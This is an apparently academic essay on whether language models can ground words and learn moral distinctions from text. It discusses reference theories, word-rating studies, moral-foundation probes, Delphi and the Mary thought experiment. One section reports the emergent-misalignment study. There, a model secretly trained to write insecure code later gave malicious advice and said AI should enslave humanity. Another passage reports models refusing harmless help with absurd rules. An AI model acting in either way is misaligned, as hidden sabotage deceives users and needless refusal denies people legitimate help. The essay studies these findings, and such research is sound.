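On their account, an internal state is about something if it meets two conditions. First, the state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system uses this information. Second, the state has the function of carrying that information. They take this idea of function from biology. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped past animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, some cells in the brain's visual cortex have the function of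 detecting edges. The second condition matters because it makes mistakes possible. These cells misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, whereas smoke without fire misrepresents nothing, because smoke does not have the function of indicating fire.

Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. People see and handle things and write about them, and models learn the patterns this leaves in text. Most people likewise know about enriched uranium only through other people's words, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Models differ from us in depending on other people's words for everything.

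The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns post-training. If the judges always prefer the more truthful answer, training strengthens the internal states that helped produce it. Those states persist because they carried accurate information about the world, just as hearts persist because they pumped blood. The model can still make factual errors, since a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it.

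Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone is sometimes enough. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nobody told it the rules or showed it a board, but it developed internal states that encode which squares hold its own pieces, which hold its opponent's, and which are empty. When researchers changed one of these states so that an opponent's piece became the network's own, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in some domains, because Othello has strict rules and a small number of possible pieces and squares, unlike most of what people write about.

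The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that post-training is fairly marginal. Pretraining produces most of a model's abilities, so it would be odd if post-training determined whether the model means anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that capability and meaning are separate matters. Some simple animals have internal states that are about things, and a very capable system might have none.

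Their account also implies that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They are not necessary because text and feedback can meet both conditions. To show that they are not sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP gets a little sensorimotor grounding, but its training rewards only correct matches and sets no clear standard of being right about the world. On their view, a body can help only if the model learns from using it. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps for a robot to carry out, but it is not trained on whether the robot succeeds, so its words refer no better than they did without the robot. They contrast this with newer systems such as Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement, so that some of its internal states survive because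 they help it act successfully.

### What this kind of reference is worth

Harnad rejects this solution. In the Skywritings post he says that vectors are symbols too, since a computer can do arithmetic on marks without knowing what they stand for. He thinks a model's words mean something to its readers, who have grounded them, but nothing to the model. He would be ready to believe that a robot meant what it said if it could recognise and handle things as people do over a lifetime. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

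The argument from feedback is also weaker for moral words than for factual ones. Judges reward the answer that seems true to them, so training may select states that track what judges believe rather than how things are. This makes little difference for dates and boiling points, which judges can look up, but they have no similar way to check whether an act was cruel. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that developers also train models to be helpful and harmless, and that whether an answer harms someone depends on the world. But a judge usually sees only the answer and has to guess at the harm.

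Rhee objects instead to Coelho Mollo and Millière's description of reference as a representation "hooking onto" something, which suggests a single link between a word and an object. Rhee thinks reference is better understood as a "profile", an organised set of abilities to use a word, tell similar cases apart, accept corrections and draw the right inferences. Nobody can inspect the link between another person's word "Paris" and the city. We credit people with referring to Paris because they can say what it is the capital of, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, and accept correction when they confuse the two.

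Rhee argues that because people have used words in these organised ways, their text contains traces of the profiles, and training spreads those traces across a model's weights. One piece of evidence comes from Anthropic researchers, who found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model brought the bridge into its answers. Rhee concludes that models may have a "derivative" form of reference, inherited from human language. Human profiles also include perception, memory and feeling, which Rhee says models lack.

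For a word like "cruel", Rhee's account is more useful than the picture of a hook because it gives a list of things to check: whether a model can tell cruelty from strictness, notice when a kind act has a cruel purpose, and withdraw the word when told that the person holding the knife was a surgeon. The account also makes it easier for a model to qualify as understanding the word, since a model could show all these abilities in text. Harnad would say that a model could have them all without understanding anything.

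Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with grounded states understands language or knows anything. The edge-detecting cells in your brain represent edges without knowing what an edge is. So a critic can accept their argument, grant that a model's word "cruel" refers to cruelty, and still deny that the model grasps what is wrong with cruelty.

Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are wrong, the critic gains little. They imagine an untrained network whose internal numbers happen to be identical to those of a trained model. It would give the same answers, but they hold that its states would refer to nothing, because it was never trained. If so, two systems could give the daughter, and everyone else, the same advice, although only one was referring to her mother. Therefore, a lack of this kind of reference can't make advice worse. It may matter for whether the model is really judging,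 but a critic who thinks that models give bad moral advice needs evidence about what they fail to learn.

### What people know that text may leave out

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 English words, using the same questions that people had answered in two large surveys. One survey, with 829 participants, covered seven "non-sensorimotor" dimensions, including valence (how good or bad a thing is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is). The other, with 3,500 participants, covered six senses and five parts of the body, with questions such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through movements of the torso.

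Xu and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Against the average human ratings, GPT-3.5 scored 0.90 and GPT-4 scored 0.93 on valence, and both scored 0.64 on arousal. They also compared the models with individual people, because people disagree with each other. The table counts the cases, each being one model on one dimension, in which the model showed no sign of agreeing with people less than people agree with each other.

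| Type of dimension | Cases as close as another person | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 57% |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 10% |

On valence and arousal, all four models agreed with individual people more closely than people agreed with each other. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on sensory and motor dimensions. A further analysis of similarities between words again found the models closest to people on non-sensorimotor dimensions. The OpenAI models did worst on motor dimensions, but the Google models showed no reliable difference between sensory and motor dimensions.

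Unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini had been trained on images as well as text. They improved most on dimensions closely related to sight in people's ratings, including how easily one can imagine a thing and how it feels to touch. How closely a dimension was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so the images may not have caused all of the improvement. Xu and colleagues later found that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

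Xu and colleagues collected the OpenAI ratings in May and June 2023, and models have changed a great deal since then, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current ones. It is also somewhat unclear what the test measures. The models at first answered that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how much "human beings" experience each thing, which tests what a model knows about people's experience. Xu and colleagues consider two explanations for a low score on movements of the torso. It might reflect a limit on what language can convey, or only that people rarely write about what their torsos do.

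People blind from birth are a useful comparison, because they have learned about colour mainly from what others say. According to Xu and colleagues, several studies have found that blind people's colour concepts resemble those of sighted people. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues examined where the resemblance fails. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow. But both groups inferred that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. So the blind participants had missed some facts, each of which a single sentence could have taught them, but had learned the principles that explain why things have the colours they do.

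Harnad says in the Skywritings post that blind people understand what sighted people tell them because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. A blind person can learn that red is a "warm" colour and know from her own skin what warmth is. On Harnad's view, a text-only model has no such starting point. The comparison with blind people shows that language can largely make up for one missing sense, but not that it could make up for all of them at once.

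More recently, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It asked each model for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and verbal association. Compared with people, the models gave many more verbal associations and fewer emotions and internal states. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, whereas two groups of people would have reached about 0.97 with each other. A second experiment with different words gave 0.37 against 0.92. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

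The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the figure of 0.97 comes from comparing the averages of two groups. One person's answers would agree less closely with a group's average. The human participants in the first experiment also responded to German words, which the models saw in translation. But the second experiment makes translation an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, and the shortage of emotions appeared in every model.

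The models did much better in another experiment, where the researchers asked them directly to rate how strongly they related 751 nouns to each of 14 dimensions, including morality. The best model reached 0.76, against a human figure of about 0.87, and larger models did better than smaller ones. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing freely. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have the information about feelings and senses but don't bring it up unprompted as people do. They found that post-training contributes to the gap, since models with only pretraining were moderately closer to people.

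This pattern fits the distinction between moral reasoning and moral acuity. An AI adviser that responds to "betrayal" first with "treason" and "trust", and says that it hurts only when asked, might reason well about a case but overlook how someone in it feels. But listing properties of single nouns is a very different task from answering a letter about a dying mother, and the letter itself would prompt a model to take feelings into account.

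### Whether "cruel" is more like "red" or more like "Tuesday"

Nobody can see or hear that it is Tuesday. A child learns the word by learning the order of the days and what people do on them, and needs somebody to say which day it is. Blind people can understand it fully. But someone who has never seen red has missed something that most people associate with the word "red", even if they know a great deal about the colour. Text should be able to teach moral words if they are like "Tuesday", but it may leave something out if they are like "red".

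"Unfair", like "Tuesday", seems to get its meaning largely from relations that language describes well. Suppose Anna and Ben do the same job. Anna works three hours and gets £60, and Ben works two hours and gets £40. They both earn £20 an hour, so the difference looks fair. But it no longer looks fair if the manager sent Ben home early because she dislikes his accent. A reader who has never earned a wage can follow this, because the unfairness depends on how the hours, the payments and the manager's reasons are related. Coelho Mollo and Millière say something similar about "democracy" and "university", which people learn from social practices and other people's words, not from contact with particular documents or buildings.

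The comparison with "Tuesday" is imperfect because the calendar is a convention. A government could change the calendar so that tomorrow was Tuesday, but it could not make Ben's treatment fair by declaring it fair. This difference concerns what makes a moral claim true, and it doesn't show that anyone needs eyes or a body to learn the word "fair".

The meaning of "cruel" involves both motive and suffering. If two people each set a dog's broken leg without a painkiller, one because there is none left and the other because he enjoys hearing the dog yelp, the dog suffers equally, but only the second person is cruel. Text can explain this difference in motive as easily as it explained the manager's. But "pain" seems much more like "red", and someone who did not know what "pain" was about could not know what "cruel" was about, whatever they knew about motives.

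This suggests that Harnad's problem is narrower for morality than it first appears. Even if he is right that about 1,000 words need direct grounding, "unfair" and "cruel" may not be among them, because people can explain both in other terms. But "pain", "hungry" and a few other words that moral words depend on might be. Whether a reader who has never felt pain understands "pain" well enough to judge cruelty is a question about felt experience, and more camera images would not answer it.

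The ratings Xu and colleagues collected offer limited support for this picture. Models agreed best with people on valence, the dimension closest to moral evaluation. They agreed least on smells and torso movements, which rarely decide whether an act is cruel. But valence covers anything good or bad, including holidays and toothache, so close agreement on it does not show that a model distinguishes a cruel act from an unfortunate one.

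### Whether sharing a word's use is enough

In *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023), Mark Pock, Andre Ye and Jared Moore propose a general theory of meaning that extends beyond humans, and argue that language models are "meaning-agents" under it. They describe morality, gender and race as constructions of human society, and argue that a model that has learned from society's language already grasps them "in concept", before anyone trains it to behave well. They infer that, on some ethical views, the usual methods of training models towards approved values may be of limited use or even harmful, and that models without such training might help us improve our moral philosophy.

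Their argument is strongest if moral words are like "Tuesday". A day is Tuesday because people treat it as Tuesday, so anyone who has fully learned how people use the word knows everything there is to know about it. If people also make morality through their practices, then a model that has learned those practices from text has not missed anything else that moral words refer to. People who think moral truths don't depend on what society accepts will reject this step. So will people who think morality is partly constructed but that taking part in the construction requires more than language, such as making promises and being held to them.

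The main objection is that two speakers can use a word in the same way without referring to the same thing. Hilary Putnam made this point in 1975 with an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on Twin Earth used the word "water" just as people on Earth did, but they were talking about a different substance. A model could likewise use "cruel" as people do while its internal states track something else. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly say that, because models are trained in such an unusual way, the content of their internal states may not match human concepts even when the words do.

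It is unclear how far Putnam's point applies to moral words. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted his story to imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to judge each other, but apply the words by different standards. Most readers feel that these people disagree with us about what is right, rather than that they are talking about something else. If they are right, sharing a moral word depends more on the part it plays in deciding what to do than on which features of the world prompt its use.

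That makes it easier in one respect for a model to share our moral words, because its word "cruel" need not apply to exactly the same things as ours. It also makes it harder in another, because to share the word fully the model would have to let cruelty count against doing something. An anthropologist can learn to use a community's word "taboo" without a single mistake and never avoid anything because it is taboo. She is reporting the community's judgements without making them herself. A model might likewise use "cruel" only to report how we judge.

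People also make mistakes in how they use words. Many people who wrote about slavery in the American South did not call it cruel to sell a mother away from her children. They were wrong, so the meaning of "cruel" can't simply be how most people applied it. Abolitionists could argue that they were wrong in the same language, by pointing to the mother's grief and asking what else "cruel" could mean. Text therefore preserves both the errors and the arguments against them, and Rhee includes those arguments in a word's profile. A model could learn from this record to track the suffering and motives that make an act cruel, or only to track what writers tend to condemn. The two usually coincide, so most questions won't show which one the model learned. A better test is to describe cruel acts that hardly anyone has condemned in writing, plainly and without using "cruel" or similar words.

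## What models learn about right and wrong from text

During pretraining, the training program penalises a model only for predicting the next token badly, and nobody tells the model which acts are cruel. Anyone who thinks models learn moral distinctions from text therefore has to explain how predicting tokens could teach those distinctions.

### Why prediction could teach moral distinctions

Much writing describes what someone did and how other people responded. Novels, court reports, letters of apology and family quarrels on internet forums are full of praise, blame and excuses. These responses depend on particular facts, such as whether the person meant to do harm, so a model that does not account for those facts will predict the responses badly.

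A story might begin "Tom was carrying his neighbour's vase downstairs when he tripped and smashed it. When she found out, she" and continue with "forgave him" or "called the police". In another version, Tom smashes the vase on purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neighbour forgives him in 90% of the stories about accidents and calls the police in 90% of the stories about deliberate damage, and that both kinds of story are equally common. A network that doesn't distinguish the two kinds can at best give each continuation a probability of 0.5, for an average penalty of 0.69. A network that does distinguish them, and gives 0.9 to the likelier continuation each time, has an average penalty of 0.33. Training adjusts the network to lower the penalty, which pushes it towards distinguishing accidents from deliberate damage.

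Other details of the story matter too:

| Detail in the story | What becomes likelier next | What the response depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tom tripped | An apology, then forgiveness | Intention |
| Tom threw the vase at the wall | Anger, or the police | Intention |
| She had twice asked him not to move it | An apology, then a reproach | Carelessness |
| He dropped it to catch a falling child | Thanks | Justification |
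| Tom is three years old | A sigh and a dustpan | Capacity to know better |

A network can't respond reliably just by looking for words such as "smashed" or "threw", because "he didn't throw it, he tripped" and "he didn't trip, he threw it" contain the same words but call for opposite responses.

The neighbour may also be unfair. If the story has shown that she despises Tom's family, she may well call the police over an accident, and a good model has to predict that. To do so, it has to track both what Tom did and how she is likely to see it. Predicting unfair blame is different from recognising it as unfair, but her sister may say "Oh, for heaven's sake, he tripped" in the next paragraph, and the model has to predict that too.

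This argument shows only that training rewards a model for tracking morally relevant features. The model might still fail to learn them, or learn a shortcut that works nearly as often.

### A moral direction, and Delphi

In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported that a language model's vectors contained a "moral direction". Phrases for things people think one should do lay towards one end, and phrases for things one should not do lay towards the other. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites this early result among the evidence that a model can acquire moral abstractions without explicit moral training. However, a single direction can't distinguish cruelty from disloyalty, and it might partly reflect whether a phrase sounds pleasant.

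Delphi was a more ambitious attempt. For *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took a pretrained network that had already learned to answer common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. People could type in a situation and get a short verdict, and the public demonstration received more than four million queries. Its verdicts were that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. It classed throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous, and throwing a meatball as rude.

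On situations it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgement 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, without that training, managed 60.2%. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the same team reports that GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, and that GPT-4 reached 79.5% without any. They conclude that models need explicit moral teaching. But another of their results suggests that earlier training had already done much of the work, because Delphi reached 86.9% after seeing only 0.1% of the examples. (Many of the judgements may also have been easy to guess.)

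Small changes in wording were a serious problem for models around 2022. *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022) describes a prompting method with which GPT-3 beat average human accuracy on a set of common-sense moral questions. But rewording the scenarios could reverse GPT-3's verdicts, even when what happened in them didn't really change. Larger models did worse on some examples. People also made many mistakes on the same questions, but for other reasons, such as misreading.

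In *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues later gave the reworded scenarios to GPT-4, which got most of them right. One of its remaining errors was to class as safe poking somebody an inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, where the eye is. This was a mistake about faces, since GPT-4 would presumably have classed poking somebody in the eye as wrong. So the reversals were a real weakness of GPT-3 but not a fixed limit on learning from text. Albrecht and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 reasoned better or had benefited from some other kind of further training, since right answers alone don't show how a model reached them.

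### How a probe works

A linear probe is a tool for finding out what information a model's vectors contain. A researcher feeds the model sentences of two kinds, say moral and neutral, records the vector that each one produces at some layer, and trains a very small classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The model itself does not change. The classifier computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the model's vector for the sentence, w is a list of weights, b is a single number, and p is the probability that the sentence is of the first kind. The term w·h means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

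Suppose the model's vectors contain only two numbers, and training the probe gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. "She stole money from the till" produces h = (2, 1), so the score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and p is 0.88. "She counted money from the till" produces h = (1, 2), so the score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, and p is 0.27. The probe classifies both correctly. Its weights also define a direction, the one in which moving a vector raises the score fastest. Researchers can therefore train several probes and compare their directions on the same scale as the sentences about dogs, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

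### Six moral concerns inside a model

Two studies from 2026 looked for the categories of moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed to describe what people moralise about. The original foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberty was added later. The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, form one cluster, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into groups, form another.

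Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained one probe for each of the six foundations on small open models that had only been pretrained. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one about the foundation and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. The probes were nearly always right on new sentences. There were only 16 test sentences per foundation, so the exact scores mean little, but accuracy rose sharply during training. The same method did no better than chance (51%) on an untrained network, then reached 73% after 1,000 steps of training and 97% after 5,000, so the network had picked up the distinctions by predicting text.

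The six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. If they had been almost identical, the model would have had only a general detector for moral content. Six probes for non-moral features, such as tense and sentiment, averaged only 0.013, so the moral directions are mostly distinct but share something. What they share may not be morality as such, because sentences about betrayal and abuse are also emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether emotionally charged sentences with no moral content would share it too.

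The study found no evidence of the theory's two groups. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the arrangement to corpus statistics, meaning which ideas tend to appear in similar contexts in the training text. Both care and sanctity involve protecting something vulnerable. But six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so this test could not have reached the usual standard of statistical significance with any data. The two groups might still exist even though the test did not detect them.

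Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. If the model represents this dilemma partly by combining its representations of care and authority, the dilemma's direction should lie partly in the plane defined by the care and authority directions. To measure the share that lies in the plane, we scale the dilemma's direction to length 1, project it onto the plane, and square the length of the projection. A projection of length 0.34 gives a share of 0.12.

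On average, the plane defined by a dilemma's two moral foundations accounted for a 0.118 share of the dilemma's direction, about 2.7 times the 0.044 share for planes defined by two unrelated foundations. The two matching foundations usually contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model represents the moral tension itself and has not already settled it in favour of one side. This inference is stronger than the results support. About 88% of each dilemma's direction lies outside the plane, and the study suggests that much of that reflects style, because the dilemmas were little stories and the other sentences were plain statements. The probes also learned to separate dilemmas from neutral text, which does not require the model to settle the dilemma.

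Yu and colleagues studied 14 larger models, seven only pretrained and seven also post-trained. They derived a direction for each of five moral foundations from short scenarios, then tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven pretrained-only models, every direction separated the relevant posts from others, though sometimes only slightly. They also found narrower features within these directions. In one model, care split into features for physical suffering and for emotional distress.

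### What a probe cannot show

A probe can show that a model's vectors carry information about betrayal, but not that the model uses this information when it answers a question. The probe may also detect something other than what the researcher intended, as the problem of emotionally charged sentences shows.

Changing the vectors is a better test of whether a model uses them. Yu and colleagues added a foundation's direction to a model's internal state while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. Its answers moved towards that foundation, and subtracting the direction moved them away. This worked in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Strengthening a foundation also shifted answers about political ideology as research on people would predict, with loyalty, authority and sanctity linked to conservatism. So these directions can influence what a model says about morality. The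 experiments don't show how much they normally contribute when the model advises somebody about a dying mother, or that the model treats betrayal as a reason not to do something.

### One character out of many

The text used in pretraining includes writing by and about many kinds of people, from saints to swindlers and bigots, and a pretrained network can continue a passage in the manner of any of them. The philosopher Seth Lazar, writing for the Cosmos Institute, describes the network as something like a blend of billions of possible characters, one of which post-training brings forward. Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic have called this the "persona selection model". On this view, the assistant's moral knowledge comes largely from pretraining, and post-training mainly determines which character's judgement the model expresses.

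The results from Yu and colleagues fit this fairly well. The directions for the moral foundations already existed in the pretrained models. Post-training made care stand out more in one Llama model and weakened all five foundations in one Qwen model.

Lazar and two colleagues tested how coherent the resulting character is. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the last. For example, the versions might range from saving one life to saving a thousand. They had models choose repeatedly between these versions and other statements. A coherent model should pick a version more often as the reason for it gets stronger. A pretrained model, GLM 4.5 Base, scored 10%, and the best post-trained models scored between 70% and 80%. Those were different models, so post-training may not account for the whole gap. The post-trained models were also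 more coherent on subjects close to their post-training. Lazar suspects that on unfamiliar subjects the character gives way to the original jumble, but he has not yet tested this.

The selected character's moral judgements also differ from those of the average member of the public. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did. They were more lenient about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The more capable models differed more from the public. Models from the same company tended to resemble one another, which suggests that post-training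 is the cause, but Kirgis could not rule out the pretraining text.

Post-training can also make moral judgement worse. Lazar and colleagues found that models often refuse to help people get round unjust or absurd rules, even when helping would harm nobody. Lazar blames post-training because he thinks the models can see when a rule does not deserve obedience.

### When narrow training spoils a character

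In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an unexpected result called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no moral discussion. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or said that AI should enslave humanity. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind.

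In a second version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code to teach a class on security. The assistant's code was the same, but training on it did not have this effect. The model had apparently generalized from the deceit in the first version. A programmer who secretly sabotages a stranger's work resembles the villains in the training text much more than one who helps a teacher does. The easiest way for the network to become more likely to write such code may have been to become more like a villain in general.

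This is good evidence that models link moral traits together. If a model had learned thousands of separate facts about which acts people condemn, training it to write bad code should have changed little besides how it wrote code. The experiment also supports the argument from prediction, because the effect depended on whether the model was deceiving somebody or doing what they asked, which is a moral difference rather than one in the code.

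It is much less reassuring about the assistant's good character. A decent programmer whose employer made her write insecure code for a month would probably not end up wanting to enslave humanity. The model seems to have learned that vices tend to go together, as they do in many stories, but its own virtues were easy to dislodge. Most of its answers were still acceptable, so the training had made a bad character more likely to appear rather than replacing the original one.

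### Whether text records only opinion

The most obvious objection remains that text records what people say about right and wrong, and people are often mistaken. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare moral judgement with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would still be bad at mathematics, because it would reproduce their mistakes, including the common belief that division always makes a number smaller. They think Delphi similarly predicted people's moral judgements without being good at moral judgement itself.

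Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, make a related case against Delphi. They argue that such a system can at best mimic the particular population that supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. In their view, people continually work out ethics by arguing and by dissenting from accepted norms, so an average of existing opinions can't replace that process. They also point out that Delphi's verdicts mixed several kinds of judgement. One verdict was that drinking soy milk is bad if you're allergic to soy, which is medical advice. Another was that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're a Mormon, which is a religious rule.

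The objection is strong against Delphi, which learned from verdicts and returned verdicts. It is weaker against a model trained on ordinary text, because that text includes dissenters' arguments as well as the opinions they attacked, as the writing about slavery does. Current models, unlike Delphi, can also respond to a counterargument in conversation.

People also learn about right and wrong from language. Nobody works out morality alone from experience. A child hears "how would you like it if she did that to you?" long before she could have thought of it herself. Leon Li and Michael Tomasello, cited by Yu and colleagues, argue that people use language to start, maintain and revise moral norms. Many children grow up to criticise their parents' morals, so learning from other people's words can produce more than a copy of those people's opinions.

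People can question the moral views they were taught by using standards they learned in the same way. Suppose a father reads his daughter's diary but would be furious if she read his letters. He taught her that rules should apply to everybody unless there is a relevant difference. She can now ask him what the difference is. Perhaps there is one, such as that she is nine and he is worried about her, or perhaps there isn't. Either way, she is using one thing he taught her to question another. This requires no source of moral information outside what people say, and a model that has learned the same standard could apply it too.

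Lazar asks why models should learn good moral reasoning when the text contains so much bad reasoning. One possible answer is that bad arguments fail in many different ways, whereas good ones rely on the same few considerations, so a network that learns by finding patterns will learn the good ones more thoroughly. Many people in the text also point out what is wrong with bad arguments. But this explanation works only for mistakes that vary from one writer to the next. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the network will learn that pattern just as thoroughly.

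Models trained on text full of mathematical errors have produced new proofs, so a model that learns from fallible writers need not repeat their errors. But a computer can check a proof, and developers can reward a model for proofs that pass. Moral conclusions have no such check and can be tested only by more argument or by the approval of whoever is judging.

In an online debate published as *Dialogue*, the AI researcher known as Davidad says he thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what goodness is. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent versions. His opponent thinks that nobody, human or machine, has found a single concept of goodness, and that models give contradictory answers depending on how one asks.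 Davidad's confidence rests largely on long conversations with the models. His opponent considers these a poor guide, because people's thinking adapts to whatever they spend time with, whether or not it is right, and because the answers a person gets from a model tend to reflect that person's own psychology. The coherence scores of 70% or 80% fit neither view perfectly, since a chooser with no settled values would score lower and one that had fully grasped goodness ought to score higher.

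### Experience that hardly anyone writes down

Argument can correct a shared mistake only if somebody has noticed it and said so, and some people are much more able than others to put what they notice into writing. Talat and colleagues found that Delphi's training material came wholly or partly from Reddit, much of it from a forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. In the datasets that described the people who supplied the judgements, those people were overwhelmingly white and American. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that training mainly on English text biases models towards the values of Western, educated and fairly rich societies, and that using several languages may not remove the bias.

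Better sampling could fix part of this, because there is plenty of writing in Bengali and Swahili. It would do less for people who write nothing. Most people who have ever lived could not read, and what survives about servants and labourers is often what their employers thought of them. Babies, people with advanced dementia and animals leave no account of how others treat them. The mother in the hospice is in a similar position, because few people write in the last fortnight of their lives. Most of what a model has learned about dying therefore comes from relatives, nurses and novelists.

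People who write about dying patients are often perceptive, and some have changed how hospices work. But they write about what they could see, and a relative may describe a death as peaceful because the patient was quiet. If she was quiet because she was too weak to complain, a model has little chance of learning that from the relative's account. A chaplain who has sat with many such patients might notice a clenched hand. The chaplain can't feel the patient's pain directly either, but she has met people who never wrote anything down, and she has been in pain herself.

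## Felt experience and knowing that suffering is bad

Perhaps the model lacks the chaplain's first-hand experience of pain. Most people learned that pain is bad by feeling it, long before anyone told them, and a being that had never felt anything might only be able to repeat what others say about it. Such a being would lack phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for it to be in some state, such as the pain of touching a hot stove.

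### A reader who has never felt anything

The best-known argument that some knowledge comes only from experience is about colour. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to "investigate the world from a black and white room" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*). She learns every physical fact about colour vision, then leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought she would learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

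Guy Kahane gave the story a moral turn. In *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009), he asks what happens when someone who has never felt pain feels it, and argues that this person gains new knowledge about what there is reason to do. His target was the theory that a person's reasons depend on her existing motives, and he was not writing about machines. But a critic of language models can adapt the idea. Imagine Vera, who has read everything that anyone has written about pain, from textbooks to diaries, and who has never felt pain, pleasure or anything else. The critic can argue as follows:

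1. To know that suffering is bad, one has to know what suffering is like.
2. One can learn what suffering is like only by suffering.
3. Vera has never suffered.

It follows that Vera does not know that suffering is bad. Someone who doesn't know that can hardly know what is wrong with cruelty or neglect. Vera therefore lacks basic moral knowledge, and so does a language model if it feels nothing.

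### Whether experience teaches a fact or an ability

The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis agreed that seeing red changes Mary, but denied that she learns a fact. They thought she gains abilities, such as recognising, remembering and imagining red. Lewis compared her to a simple machine that recognises patterns by matching them against stored templates, and that can make a template only when someone shows it the pattern. If we give the machine a full written description of a new pattern, it has all the information but still lacks the ability to recognise the pattern.

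On this view, if Vera burned her hand, she would gain the ability to remember and imagine burns, but she would learn no new fact about them. She could have known all along that they are bad. So the second premise might be true without leaving any gap in her moral knowledge.

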